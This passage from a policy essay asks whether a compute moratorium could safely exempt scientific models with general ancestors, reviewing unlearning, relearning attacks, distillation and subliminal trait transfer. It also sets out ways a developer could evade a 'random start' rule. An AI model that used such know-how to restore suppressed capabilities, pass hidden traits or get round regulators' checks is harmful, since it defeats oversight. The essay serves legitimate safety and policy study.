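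An early experiment also weakly suggests that ether0 could have done without DeepSeek-R1. The model learned to plan single reaction steps without worked answers to imitate, going from no correct answers to some. The team used worked answers in the final design to speed up learning. A ban on using general models as teachers might have slowed the project, while a ban on starting from a Mistral model would have prevented anything like the ether0 that was built.

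### Evo 2 and other biological models

Unlike GPT-4b micro and ether0, Evo 2, from the biology research organisation Arc Institute, appears to have no text model in its ancestry. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained on DNA that can predict the effects of genetic changes and help design new sequences. The training data consisted of over 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, from more than 128,000 genomes, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*. A regulator would still have to ask the Arc Institute which weights training started from.

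The larger version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, according to *From rules to foundation models*, a review of machine learning for RNA design. By the usual estimate, training it took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than twice the MIRI draft's highest limit, so the Arc Institute would have needed an exemption. FutureHouse, which started from a general model, would not even have had to report its training runs. A rule based on the computation in each run can therefore be hardest on developers who don't start from a general model, because they can't build on computation someone else has already done.

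Not every biological model needs a run that large. OpenProtein.AI claims in *A multimodal foundation model for controllable protein generation and representation learning* that its 182-million-parameter model, PoET-2, outperforms protein models many times larger. This is the company's own claim, but it suggests that good design can replace a lot of computation in some fields.

The Evo family also includes a model, Evo 1.5, that a "from scratch" requirement would exclude for no good reason. According to *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, Evo 1.5 extends the pretraining of an earlier Evo model by 50%. That earlier model also learned from DNA, so a rule against general ancestors would allow Evo 1.5. A rule requiring random starting weights would forbid it and make its developers repeat the earlier training.

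### General models as protein designers in 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind in April 2026. Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026) describes it as a large language model trained on common biology workflows, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* describes an add-on that connects it to more than 50 biological databases and tools. OpenAI says a later version combines GPT-5.5's coding and tool use with stronger drug discovery. This suggests that it was built from a general model, though shared abilities don't prove shared weights. Because the model is supposed to keep its general abilities, an exemption based on its scientific subject would allow the combination of general and scientific ability that the moratorium is meant to control.

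By November, OpenAI was using its general models for protein design without retraining them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that they matched or outperformed specialised models on most of its computational tests. One of these, MotifBench, tests the design of proteins around specified structural features. In a preliminary analysis, 43.7% of an internal model's designs met the criteria, against 27.8% for the specialised model RFdiffusion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). In the laboratory, 35 of 322 proteins based on shapes generated by GPT-6.2 bound to their targets. Specialised models had supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to make.

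Outside tests support this for some tasks. Xinming Tu, a researcher at Phylo, found that Anthropic's latest Claude models predicted sequences of little-known bacterial proteins better than specialised protein language models did, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*.

Specialised models are still far ahead at predicting a protein's whole structure. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's best internal model averaged 0.38 and the specialised ESMFold2 averaged 0.93, according to HeadTopics' Japanese report *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明*. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets* that Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, expects specialised models to remain better at most individual tasks.

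These comparisons don't measure how much starting from a general model helps, either. HeadTopics reports criticism that OpenAI has not disclosed what biological data it trained its models on. GPT-6 may be good at proteins because reasoning it learned from text carries over, because it trained on a lot of biological data, or both.

### What a from-scratch rule would cost

How much researchers would lose would depend heavily on the field. Where raw data are plentiful, as with DNA and protein sequences, they can train good models without building on a general model. They would lose the ability to prompt the models in plain English, and some would need much more computation, so an exemption would have to raise the computation limit for them. The loss in performance is unknown, but Evo 2 and ESMFold2 suggest that it would be modest for tasks that consist of reading or predicting biological structure.

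Chemistry work like ether0 would be set back much more. FutureHouse trained on roughly 50,000 examples per task, which is feasible in many sciences, and relied on Mistral Small for language and background knowledge. Taken at face value, the reaction results suggest that a team without that starting model might need about ten times as many examples, though I would treat this as a rough guess because the two models compared differed in many other ways. For properties that must be measured in a laboratory, even doubling the number of examples could make a project infeasible.

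Rebuilding the general starting model would also take FutureHouse's 384 chips almost three months at 40% of their peak speed, since the pretraining run used 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Repeating that run would exceed the MIRI draft's highest limit and produce another general model, so a moratorium could hardly allow it as a way of complying.

Scientists could recover some of the loss by prompting existing general models, which the MIRI draft would let them keep running. The GPT-6 results make this more attractive than it was when FutureHouse built ether0. Prompting would not help groups that need to train on confidential measurements, or groups whose tasks general models handle poorly, as they did with molecules before ether0.

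A laboratory could replace much of this guesswork by training two identical 8-billion-parameter networks on the same 400 billion protein tokens, one from random weights and one from a general checkpoint, and comparing them on the same scientific tasks. Together the runs would take fairly little compute, about 4 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly a month on 16 H100s by the MIRI commentary's estimate. Neither OpenAI nor FutureHouse reported such a comparison for its model. A second pair of runs on a small chemistry dataset would matter even more, because starting from a general checkpoint seems to help most there.

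## The Deep Ignorance experiments on what training leaves behind

ether0's chemistry training may have erased its ability to hold a conversation, or only stopped the model from showing it. The case for an exemption depends heavily on which of these narrow training usually does. If long narrow training erases what a general checkpoint knew, a protein model with a general ancestor ends up much like one without, and a regulator can mostly ignore where the weights came from. If the ability survives in a dormant form, somebody could bring it back later with far less computation than it originally took.

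Researchers use a relearning test to try to tell whether a model has lost knowledge or only stopped showing it. They briefly retrain the model on the missing subject, do the same with a model that never learned it, and compare how fast the two improve. If both improve at the same pace, the first model probably had nothing left to recover. If the first improves much faster, its weights still held some of what it once learned.

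### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues made an early argument for dormancy in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023). They trained small networks on artificial tasks, such as counting one letter in a string, and then fine-tuned them to count a different letter. The networks often kept their old counting ability and learned a small correction on top, which they call a wrapper. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought the old behaviour back.

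They found something similar in small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. One fine-tuned model started with twists in 12% of its stories, exactly the same as a model that had never seen a twist in training. After 30 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned model had reached 56% and the comparison model 31%. By 3,000 steps the gap had closed. (Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each probably rests on only 16 stories.)

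The fine-tuning covered by Jain and colleagues' claim is much lighter than a biology laboratory's main training run. They limited the claim to small datasets and to learning rates (which set how far each step moves the weights) ten to a thousand times lower than in pretraining. Fine-tuning sometimes did change the underlying computation at the higher rates they tried. Their result is a good reason to doubt that a short fine-tune removes anything, but it provides little evidence about the effect of training on 400 billion protein tokens.

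### Never learning compared with unlearning

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared models that had never learned biology relevant to biological weapons with models that had learned it and then had it suppressed. The paper measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones.

The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. By the usual estimate, each run took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, so it would have needed approval under the MIRI draft. The team trained the baseline model on the full dataset and the others on filtered data. To build the filters, it used Llama 3.3 70B, a general model, to extract key terms from 24,453 specialist documents, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. The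 stricter filter removed all flagged documents, or 8.42% of the pretraining set. The looser filter also removed all flagged documents from pretraining, but for the last 50 billion tokens of training, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

For comparison, the team tried to suppress the baseline model's knowledge after training, using a method called circuit breaking. Circuit breaking trains small add-on matrices (adapters) to scramble the model's internal signals whenever it processes text on the unwanted subject. In some versions, the team also trained the model against deliberate disturbances to those signals.

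Before any retraining, filtering and circuit-breaking looked about equally good. Both left general knowledge nearly untouched. When the model had to rate each answer separately, filtering did better, and the filtered models scored at chance. On ordinary multiple choice, the circuit-broken models scored slightly lower than the filtered ones, even though they had learned the subject and the filtered models hadn't.

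The filtered models resisted retraining on relevant text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the suppressed models withstood. Other groups' earlier attempts at suppression had generally failed within several hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text, with no special biology in it, also quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. A user who fine-tuned a circuit-broken model for some innocent purpose could therefore restore the knowledge by accident.

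O'Brien and colleagues tested models of only one size, without the extra training that makes a chatbot, and measured only multiple-choice knowledge. They note that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms and that stronger attacks probably exist, so their tests give only a lower bound on the worst case. One attack that disturbed the models' internal signals worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple choice, but not when the models rated each answer separately.

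The filtered models also did well on questions about the forbidden subject when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking blocked this, but no defence held when the team combined retraining with such passages. This may be the more worrying finding for a moratorium, because someone can supply missing facts to a model that reads and reasons well. Ignorance of most subjects is therefore a weak safeguard in a protein model that keeps the reading ability of a general ancestor.

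*Deep Ignorance* partly supports a rule based on a model's ancestry. It shows that models with similar test scores can have very different training histories, and that the difference can show up later. But circuit breaking changes a model much less than a long training run does, so its failure to erase what a model learned earlier doesn't show that a long run would also fail.

### Two students with the same answers

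The suppressed and filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* differed in both their training data and their treatment afterwards. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in which only the starting weights differed.

They first trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They also trained an "oracle", a model of the same design that saw only the English. Then they trained two students to copy the oracle's outputs on English and Korean text alike. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both learned to reduce the same quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which at each position in the text is

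the sum over every possible next token of p × log(p / q),

where p is the oracle's probability for that token and q is the student's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For both students it fell close to zero, so both now handled Korean as badly as a model that had never learned it.

When the team retrained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, the student with the bilingual weights learned it quickly, while the student with the random start learned about as slowly as the oracle. The pattern held at every learning rate they tried and in a second experiment, where the wanted skills were addition and subtraction and the unwanted ones were multiplication and division.

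Both students had the same teacher and learned to give practically the same outputs, so the one that relearned Korean faster must have got its advantage from the copied weights. A phrase like "derived from a general model" therefore covers two different kinds of inheritance. A model that starts from a general checkpoint can carry abilities that never show in its behaviour, while one that starts from random weights and learns from a teacher gets, at least in these experiments, roughly the abilities that show in its teacher's outputs.

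A further experiment by Lee and colleagues makes the second half of this more convincing. They suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with standard methods, which left the ability dormant, and used that model as the teacher. Randomly initialized students learned its English but were much slower than the teacher to relearn Korean, in some cases nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. The students did worse where the suppression had been poor, which makes sense if a teacher passes on whatever still shows in its outputs.

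The students trained on plenty of Korean text but learned little Korean, because they were copying a teacher that predicted it badly. An inspector relying on the training files would have concluded that they had learned more. A data test can therefore overestimate what a model learned, as well as miss what it inherited.

Lee and colleagues also found that inheritance through weights comes in degrees. They took the suppressed model and damaged its weights before distilling into it:

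damaged weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random noise.

This is the same kind of weighted average as a merge, with noise in place of the second model. At α = 0 the old weights are unchanged, and at α = 1 and β = 1 the result is an ordinary random start. Adding more noise made the model relearn Korean more slowly afterwards, but also increased the computation needed to repair its English. At the strongest settings, the model was about as resistant to relearning as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation.

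So a rule that requires a "random start" would have to specify how random the initial weights must be. Otherwise, a developer could add a little noise to a general checkpoint and claim that the weights were new. At α = 0.1, most of the inherited capability would probably remain.

These were tiny models, and the method worked less well on a bigger one. In Gemma 2, a general model with 2 billion parameters, the method slowed relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by almost 5%. Lee and colleagues think they trained that model for too short a time after damaging it. The results also don't show that every model that learns from a general teacher is free of the teacher's hazardous knowledge. If the teacher writes out its reasoning in English, as DeepSeek-R1 did for ether0, the student learns directly from that English. Students can also sometimes pick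 up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits, an effect called subliminal learning.

Still, the evidence favours treating copied weights more strictly than teaching. The MIRI draft already does this partly, by setting a lower cap on fine-tuning older models.

### When forgetting is real

Researchers have known for decades that neural networks forget. *CALM* (2020) reports forgetting when language models continue pretraining on text from a specialised field. *BLOOM+1* (2022) reports that continued pretraining on new languages made BLOOM, a multilingual model, worse at an English test of whether one sentence follows from another. Larger versions of the model were no less prone to this than smaller ones. But these studies measure behaviour, and a lower score could mean that a capability was erased or that it was dormant.

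*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes to distinguish true from spurious forgetting by comparing the internal signals that a task produces before and after the new training. If the distance between them exceeds a chosen threshold, the forgetting counts as true, and the model would need extensive retraining to recover. If the signals have stayed close and only their link to the output has broken, the forgetting is spurious, and a little fine-tuning can reverse it. On this account, true forgetting is more likely after high learning rates, many passes over the data, or training on very different material with nothing done to preserve the old skills. Training on hundreds of billions of protein tokens would be a strong candidate for causing true forgetting.

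However, the distance between signals is a questionable guide. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which the signals move a long way but the knowledge survives. They trained a network on invented biographies until it could recall every fact, then trained it only on new biographies. In one version, the new answers overlapped with only one of the two old sets of facts. Recall of the other set collapsed almost at once, partly recovered even though the network never saw those facts again, and then slowly declined.

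Palit and colleagues explain this with a small model of memory. Each fact links a subject to an answer, and the network represents all subjects in partly similar ways. When the new answers all lie in one part of the vocabulary, the first training steps push every stored fact towards that part. The old facts then give wrong answers, but they keep their positions relative to each other. At the lowest point, the network still ranked the right answer to most old facts first among answers of the same kind. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the common shift starts to hurt its predictions, and further training undoes it. Meanwhile, each old fact drifts a little on its own. These small changes add up and don't reverse, causing the slow decline at the end.

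Protein training might begin in the same way. The correct outputs all come from about twenty letters, a tiny part of a language model's vocabulary, so the early steps should push every output towards amino acids and hide the model's English well before erasing it. Over hundreds of billions of tokens, though, the slow erosion would continue for a very long time. A short protein run would therefore mostly hide general ability, and a very long one may destroy a good deal of it, though nobody knows at what length the change happens. This is only a guess, because it extends a result about invented facts to a whole language.

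### General ability after protein training

Most of these experiments remove knowledge of a narrow subject from a general model. An exemption raises the reverse problem of how much general ability remains in a model that has become narrow, so the results may not carry over. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its documents, and less well for tendencies such as producing toxic text. A general model learns language and reasoning from practically every document it reads, which could make them harder to remove than a set of facts about viruses. However, a long training run on protein data also changes the weights far more than circuit breaking does.

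A direct test would be to train a general model heavily on scientific data that contains no language, then measure how fast it regains its language ability. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

The closest evidence comes from *RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a general model, on about 1.6 million proteins to predict their three-dimensional structures, and then to answer questions about what proteins do. They mixed ordinary conversations into the training throughout to preserve the model's language ability, but the model still lost 14 to 21 percentage points on four general tests.

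| Change from the original Qwen3-8B, in percentage points | Science exam questions (ARC-Challenge) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Academic subjects (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the main protein training | −17.0 | −19.4 | −14.2 | −21.1 |
| After further training to label protein functions | −23.4 | −31.6 | −18.6 | −27.3 |
| After further training to describe proteins in prose (instead of labelling) | −11.9 | −25.0 | −10.4 | −13.2 |
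| Conversations only, no proteins | −4.7 | −3.8 | −7.4 | −8.7 |

(The last row used different prompts, so it gives only a rough idea of how much of the loss came from the conversations.)

Lu and colleagues froze Qwen's own weights and trained adapters with about 700 million parameters alongside them, so the lost abilities were not erased. Anyone who removes the adapters recovers the complete original general model. But a developer can also merge adapters into the main weights and release a single file, and anyone who tested that file would see a protein model that does poorly at school mathematics.

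The third row suggests that such losses can be unstable. Training the model to write about proteins restored a good part of its mathematics score, although the training wasn't meant to teach mathematics. Ordinary conversations may also have helped, and the score for common misconceptions got worse, so this isn't a clean test of recovery.

Lu and colleagues also found that the model predicted structures partly with components it already used to process text. Seven of its attention heads, the components that let a model look back at other tokens, track which parts of a protein touch each other. In the original Qwen, the same heads match a word to an earlier occurrence of it. Switching them off while the model answered questions about distances raised its average error from 2.6 to 6.6 ångströms. If protein training reuses existing components, they have a good chance of surviving even a long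 training run.

Another experiment compared Qwen's pretrained weights with shuffled and random ones for learning to fold proteins, and the pretrained weights helped. The comparison probably overstates the value of starting from a general model, because the main weights were frozen, so the random ones stayed random for the whole run.

A model can also keep nearly all its general ability if its developers train it on enough text. *Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers as Generation Targets for Language Models* (2026) describes seven versions of a general model that continued pretraining on 2 billion tokens of protein structures and general text. None collapsed on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning on which the original scored 77.4%. They reasoned more briefly, using 331 to 379 tokens per question, compared with 661 for the original.

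There are mostly claims, rather than experiments, about what a general model retains after further training on protein sequences alone. *ProLLaMA* (2024) presents a model made by further training Meta's general-purpose LLaMA 2 on 53 million protein samples. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) asserts that ProLLaMA can still reason step by step in English but can't apply that reasoning to proteins, because the two kinds of token occupy separate spaces. This claim is part of a theoretical argument, and a relearning test would be much better evidence.

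A laboratory that compared random and general starting weights for the 8-billion-parameter protein model could add such a test by training each finished model on a further billion tokens of English, which would increase the total computation by about 0.25 per cent. If the model that started from general weights learned English no faster than the one that started from random weights, that would be good evidence of real forgetting, at least for that amount of protein training.

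### Testing the finished model instead

A regulator might hope to avoid these problems by ignoring ancestry and testing each finished model for language, coding and planning. Testing directly measures the general capability that the moratorium is about, spares harmless models with a general ancestor, and doesn't rely on anyone's records. If a model can hold a conversation and write working programs, it has general capability whatever its history, and the regulator can refuse the exemption immediately.

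Even a good score on a multiple-choice test may not show that a model knows the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing would score 25%. They also trained models on deliberately false documents about the subject, and the models' scores often went up. They suspect the documents made the models better at spotting the pattern of a right answer.

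A bad score is much harder to interpret than a good one. Lee and colleagues' two students had very different potential but almost identical outputs, so no ordinary test of their Korean could have told them apart. In *Deep Ignorance*, a regulator who relied on multiple-choice scores would have preferred the circuit-broken models, which regained their knowledge soonest.

Measuring how well a model predicts text, as Jakub Pachocki's perplexity limit would, may not help either. In the experiment with seven models and protein structures, the models' final errors on general training text ranged only from 2.166 to 2.170, but their MMLU-Pro scores differed by up to 3.7 percentage points. Someone relying on the text error would have concluded that all seven had kept their abilities equally well.

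Test results can also depend on when the test is run. In Palit and colleagues' experiment, a test during the collapse would have indicated that the network had lost the old facts, but some of them returned as the same training continued. An exempt model could conceivably fail a language test in March and pass it in June, after more training on only permitted data.

Relearning tests are much more informative, and a regulator could require them. Inspectors would hold the retrained copy during the test and destroy it afterwards. But they would need to decide how much retraining a model must withstand. The retraining in *Deep Ignorance* took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the usual estimate, and the MIRI draft would let anyone do nearly 800 times as much without reporting it. A model could withstand as much retraining as *Deep Ignorance* used and still recover its language in a longer run that nobody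 had to report.

O'Brien and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that good training material on biological weapons is scarce. The WMDP datasets and tests, for example, cost more than $200,000 to build. Ordinary English text is free, so someone trying to restore a model's general ability would not face that obstacle.

A more sensible standard would compare the computation needed to restore general ability with the computation needed to build it from nothing. If the two are nearly equal, the general ancestor has given the developer no useful head start. If restoring it takes a hundredth as much, the exemption has let through most of a general model. Inspectors would need a second model for the comparison, with the same design and protein data but trained from random initialization, which would double the computation used for protein training. Once an applicant had paid for that second model,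 she could submit it for the exemption instead, unless starting from a general model had made her first one better at biology.

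## Distillation through data that lacks the skill

A model that starts from random weights contains no copied weights, but the laboratory can still train it on a general model's outputs. Lee and colleagues found that a randomly initialized student gets roughly the abilities that show in its teacher's outputs. If those outputs are all amino-acid sequences, the student should learn only about proteins. This is probably right in most cases, but researchers have documented several students that acquired a skill or preference missing from their training examples. Whether such cases threaten an exemption depends on whether the student copies the teacher's probabilities or only its text, and on whether the two models started from the same weights.

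### Probabilities and written outputs

A network that chooses among several answers computes a number for each one, called a logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of answer i = exp(zᵢ / T) / (the sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all answers j),

where zᵢ is the logit for answer i and T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, ran the teacher on each training example at a high temperature and recorded its probabilities, p. They ran the student on the same example at the same temperature to get its probabilities, q. Then they adjusted the student's weights to reduce the loss,

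−(the sum of pᵢ × log qᵢ over all answers i),

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. After training, the student goes back to a temperature of 1. (This loss differs from the Kullback-Leibler divergence in Lee and colleagues' experiment only by an amount that the student can't change. Developers who also train on the true answers multiply the teacher's part by T², because a high temperature shrinks its effect on the weights by about that factor.)

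Suppose the training example is a picture of a handwritten 8, and the only possible answers are 8, 3 and 1. The student already gives 8 the highest probability, but it gives 3 and 1 equal probabilities. Training pushes each logit in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability.

| Answer | Teacher's logit | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 3 | Student at T = 3 | Push from the teacher's probabilities | Push from the label "8" |
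|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 0.950 | 0.67 | 0.66 | +0.01 | +0.34 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.047 | 0.24 | 0.17 | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.17 |

The label pushes 3 and 1 down equally, while the teacher's probabilities push 3 up and 1 down, so the student learns that this 8 looks a bit like a 3. The student's loss is about 0.86 before the adjustment and would be 0.83 if the student matched the teacher exactly.

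A developer who sees only the teacher's written answers gets much less information from each example. At a temperature of 1, this teacher would answer "8" about 95 times in 100, "3" about five times in 100, and "1" about once in 420. The developer could estimate the same probabilities, but only by collecting many answers. The gap is larger for a language model, which computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every position but outputs only one token. Anyone who can use a chatbot can collect its text, but a developer generally needs the teacher's weights to get the full probabilities.

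### A student that never saw a 3

Hinton and colleagues trained a teacher network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors when it learned from the labels alone, and 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20.

They then removed every 3 from the images used to train the student. The student made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, so it recognized 877 threes (87%) without having seen one in training. Most of its errors occurred because its bias for 3, a constant that the network adds to the logit for that answer, was much too low. It was low because the student had never had a picture for which 3 was the right answer. When the researchers raised this bias by 3.5, the student made 109 errors, only 14 of them on threes, so it recognized 98.6% of the threes.

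They chose 3.5 because it gave the best results on the test set, which somewhat inflates the corrected score. An informal reproduction, *MNIST distillation with omitted digit “3”*, avoided this by matching the correction to how often 3s occur in the full training set. Its student recognized 91.88% of the 3s before the correction and 97.82% after.

In a harsher version, Hinton and colleagues trained the student only on images of 7s and 8s, leaving out the other eight digits. The student got 47.3% of the test images wrong, but only 13.2% after they lowered its biases for 7 and 8.

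The students learned about 3s from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits. This doesn't require shared starting weights, since the teacher and student in the informal reproduction differed in size and random initialization. An inspector who looked only at the training images would have found no 3s and wrongly concluded that the student couldn't recognize them.

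A general language model used as the teacher for a protein model has a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000 tokens, of which only about twenty stand for amino acids. If the student copies the probabilities for the whole vocabulary, it also learns how the teacher ranks English words, though only as continuations of a protein. If the laboratory keeps only the twenty amino-acid probabilities, the student has nothing to copy about English. An exemption could easily require this, and could also require that the finished model output only amino acids.

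English also resembles proteins much less than a 3 resembles an 8. The teacher's output for an 8 contains useful information about 3s because the two digits look alike. It's hard to see how the teacher's ranking of English words after a string of amino acids could teach the student grammar. The missing-digit experiment is therefore better evidence about skills close to the training data, such as designing a kind of protein that a developer had deliberately left out of that data.

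### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a teacher model can pass a preference to a student through data that seems unrelated to it. Nature published a later version in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The researchers instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They used a filter to discard every reply that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned a student on the rest without giving it the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls much more often than it had before fine-tuning.

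In that experiment, the teacher and student came from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the earlier work the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect transferring a skill, digit classification, in a small network. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment and describes the network, which has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns from labelled digits through the first ten outputs. The student starts from the same random weights and trains only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It never sees digits, labels or the teacher's digit probabilities, yet it learns to classify digits. In the original experiment, a student that started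 from different random weights did not learn to do so.

A randomly initialized student gained a capability from data unrelated to that capability, so this is the most worrying result here for a rule that accepts any randomly initialized model.

### Why the starting weights have to match

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. The argument is short when the student is trained to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

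Let both models start from the same weights. The teacher takes one small training step on its own task, which moves its weights by ε × d, where d is the direction that reduces its error fastest and ε is a small number. For an input x, let J(x) be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about ε × J(x)d. To close that gap, the student moves its weights in the direction

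ε × (the average over inputs of J(x)ᵀJ(x)d).

Multiplying this by d, to compare the two models' directions, gives

ε × (the average over inputs of |J(x)d|²).

A square is never negative, so the student's step can't lead away from the teacher's. Unless the average is zero, a small enough step also reduces the student's error on the teacher's task. The argument holds for any inputs, which is why noise can work as well as pictures of digits.

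The theorem covers only one small step by each model, and it assumes the student trains on the teacher's actual outputs. Real training takes many thousands of steps, and in the owl experiment the student trained on a filtered sample of text. The theorem also doesn't establish how much the student improves, which could be negligible. If the models start from different weights, they have different tables J, and the final expression is no longer a square, so the student's step might help, hurt or do nothing.

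A developer trying to exploit this could give the student the same architecture and starting random weights as a general teacher, if anyone had kept those weights or the seed that generated them. The declaration "trained from random weights" would still be true. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would work with a large language model, whose weights change a lot during pretraining. But a regulator could easily prevent it by supplying the student's random seed.

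### The dispute over LoRA

Much of the research on subliminal learning in language models uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For each matrix of original weights W₀, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses

W = W₀ + (α / r) × BA.

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α controls the size of the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

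In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA. In their experiments with 10,000 lists of numbers, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Transfer was weaker at lower and higher ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) used in training, and in 12.9% without a system prompt. If subliminal learning were purely a LoRA artifact, it would hardly matter for a protein model trained from scratch, because such training changes every weight.

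Feng and colleagues replied in November, pointing out that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need much higher rates. When Feng's team tuned the rate for each rank, the peak at middle ranks disappeared and transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, however, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly.

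Training repeatedly on a small set of lists did not have the same effect. Feng and colleagues suggest that a flexible model can memorize a few thousand lists, but that with hundreds of thousands it is simpler for the model to learn the tendency that produced them. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) observes that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of independently generated examples. A pretraining run has billions, so a laboratory can't count on full training to block the effect.

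The reply shows that subliminal learning can happen without LoRA, but not how often it would happen by accident. Feng and colleagues reported results for each student at the learning rate that produced the most transfer. When they instead chose the rate as an ordinary developer would, by how well the student predicted new lists, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred, but preferences for owls and dogs barely transferred.

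*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) explains why it matters that teacher and student share a base model. An instruction such as "You love cats" adds roughly the same vector to the teacher's internal signals whatever the topic. The vector affects the teacher's answers about animals and, very slightly, its choice of numbers. A student trained to reproduce those numbers learns a similar vector, which then changes its own answers about animals. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all the transfer disappeared. A student built on a different base model represents cats differently, so the same quirks in the numbers don't give it the same preference.

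Training data can pass a preference weakly from one model family to another. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model on a million lists written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Llama model named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent of answers afterward. A Qwen model trained on the same lists named cats in 57–80% of answers.

Traits pass between models more easily through ordinary prose, probably because filters miss some of its meaning. In one dataset, a teacher model with a preference for Catholicism answered everyday questions, and another model removed every answer in which it detected the preference. Feng and colleagues still found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 of the remaining answers. When they used a different model to filter the answers, students picked up the preference about half as often.

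### What passes for a preference

A student doesn't always end up with its teacher's preference. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (October 2026), Zhao and Zhong trained students on data from teachers with one of 30 favourite colours, animals or cities, then measured how much more likely each of the 30 answers had become. A teacher that favoured emerald could make its student favour green even more than emerald. The training data included chemical element symbols and Python code as well as numbers, so material that looks scientific can carry a preference too.

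The teacher's preferred answer gained the most probability in 222 of 900 cases. With 30 possible answers, random gains would put it first in about 30 cases, so the result is evidence of transfer even though another answer gained more in the other 678. Some of the gains may have nothing to do with the teacher's preference. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even fine-tuning on data from a teacher with no preference can shift these probabilities, and that a student may pick up a trait and lose it again during the same training run.

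Students may also acquire a teacher's topic without its attitude. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that loved cats and teachers that hated them. When asked to name an animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named cats in 42% of their answers and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. Hatred transferred better for some other topics, such as the colour crimson.

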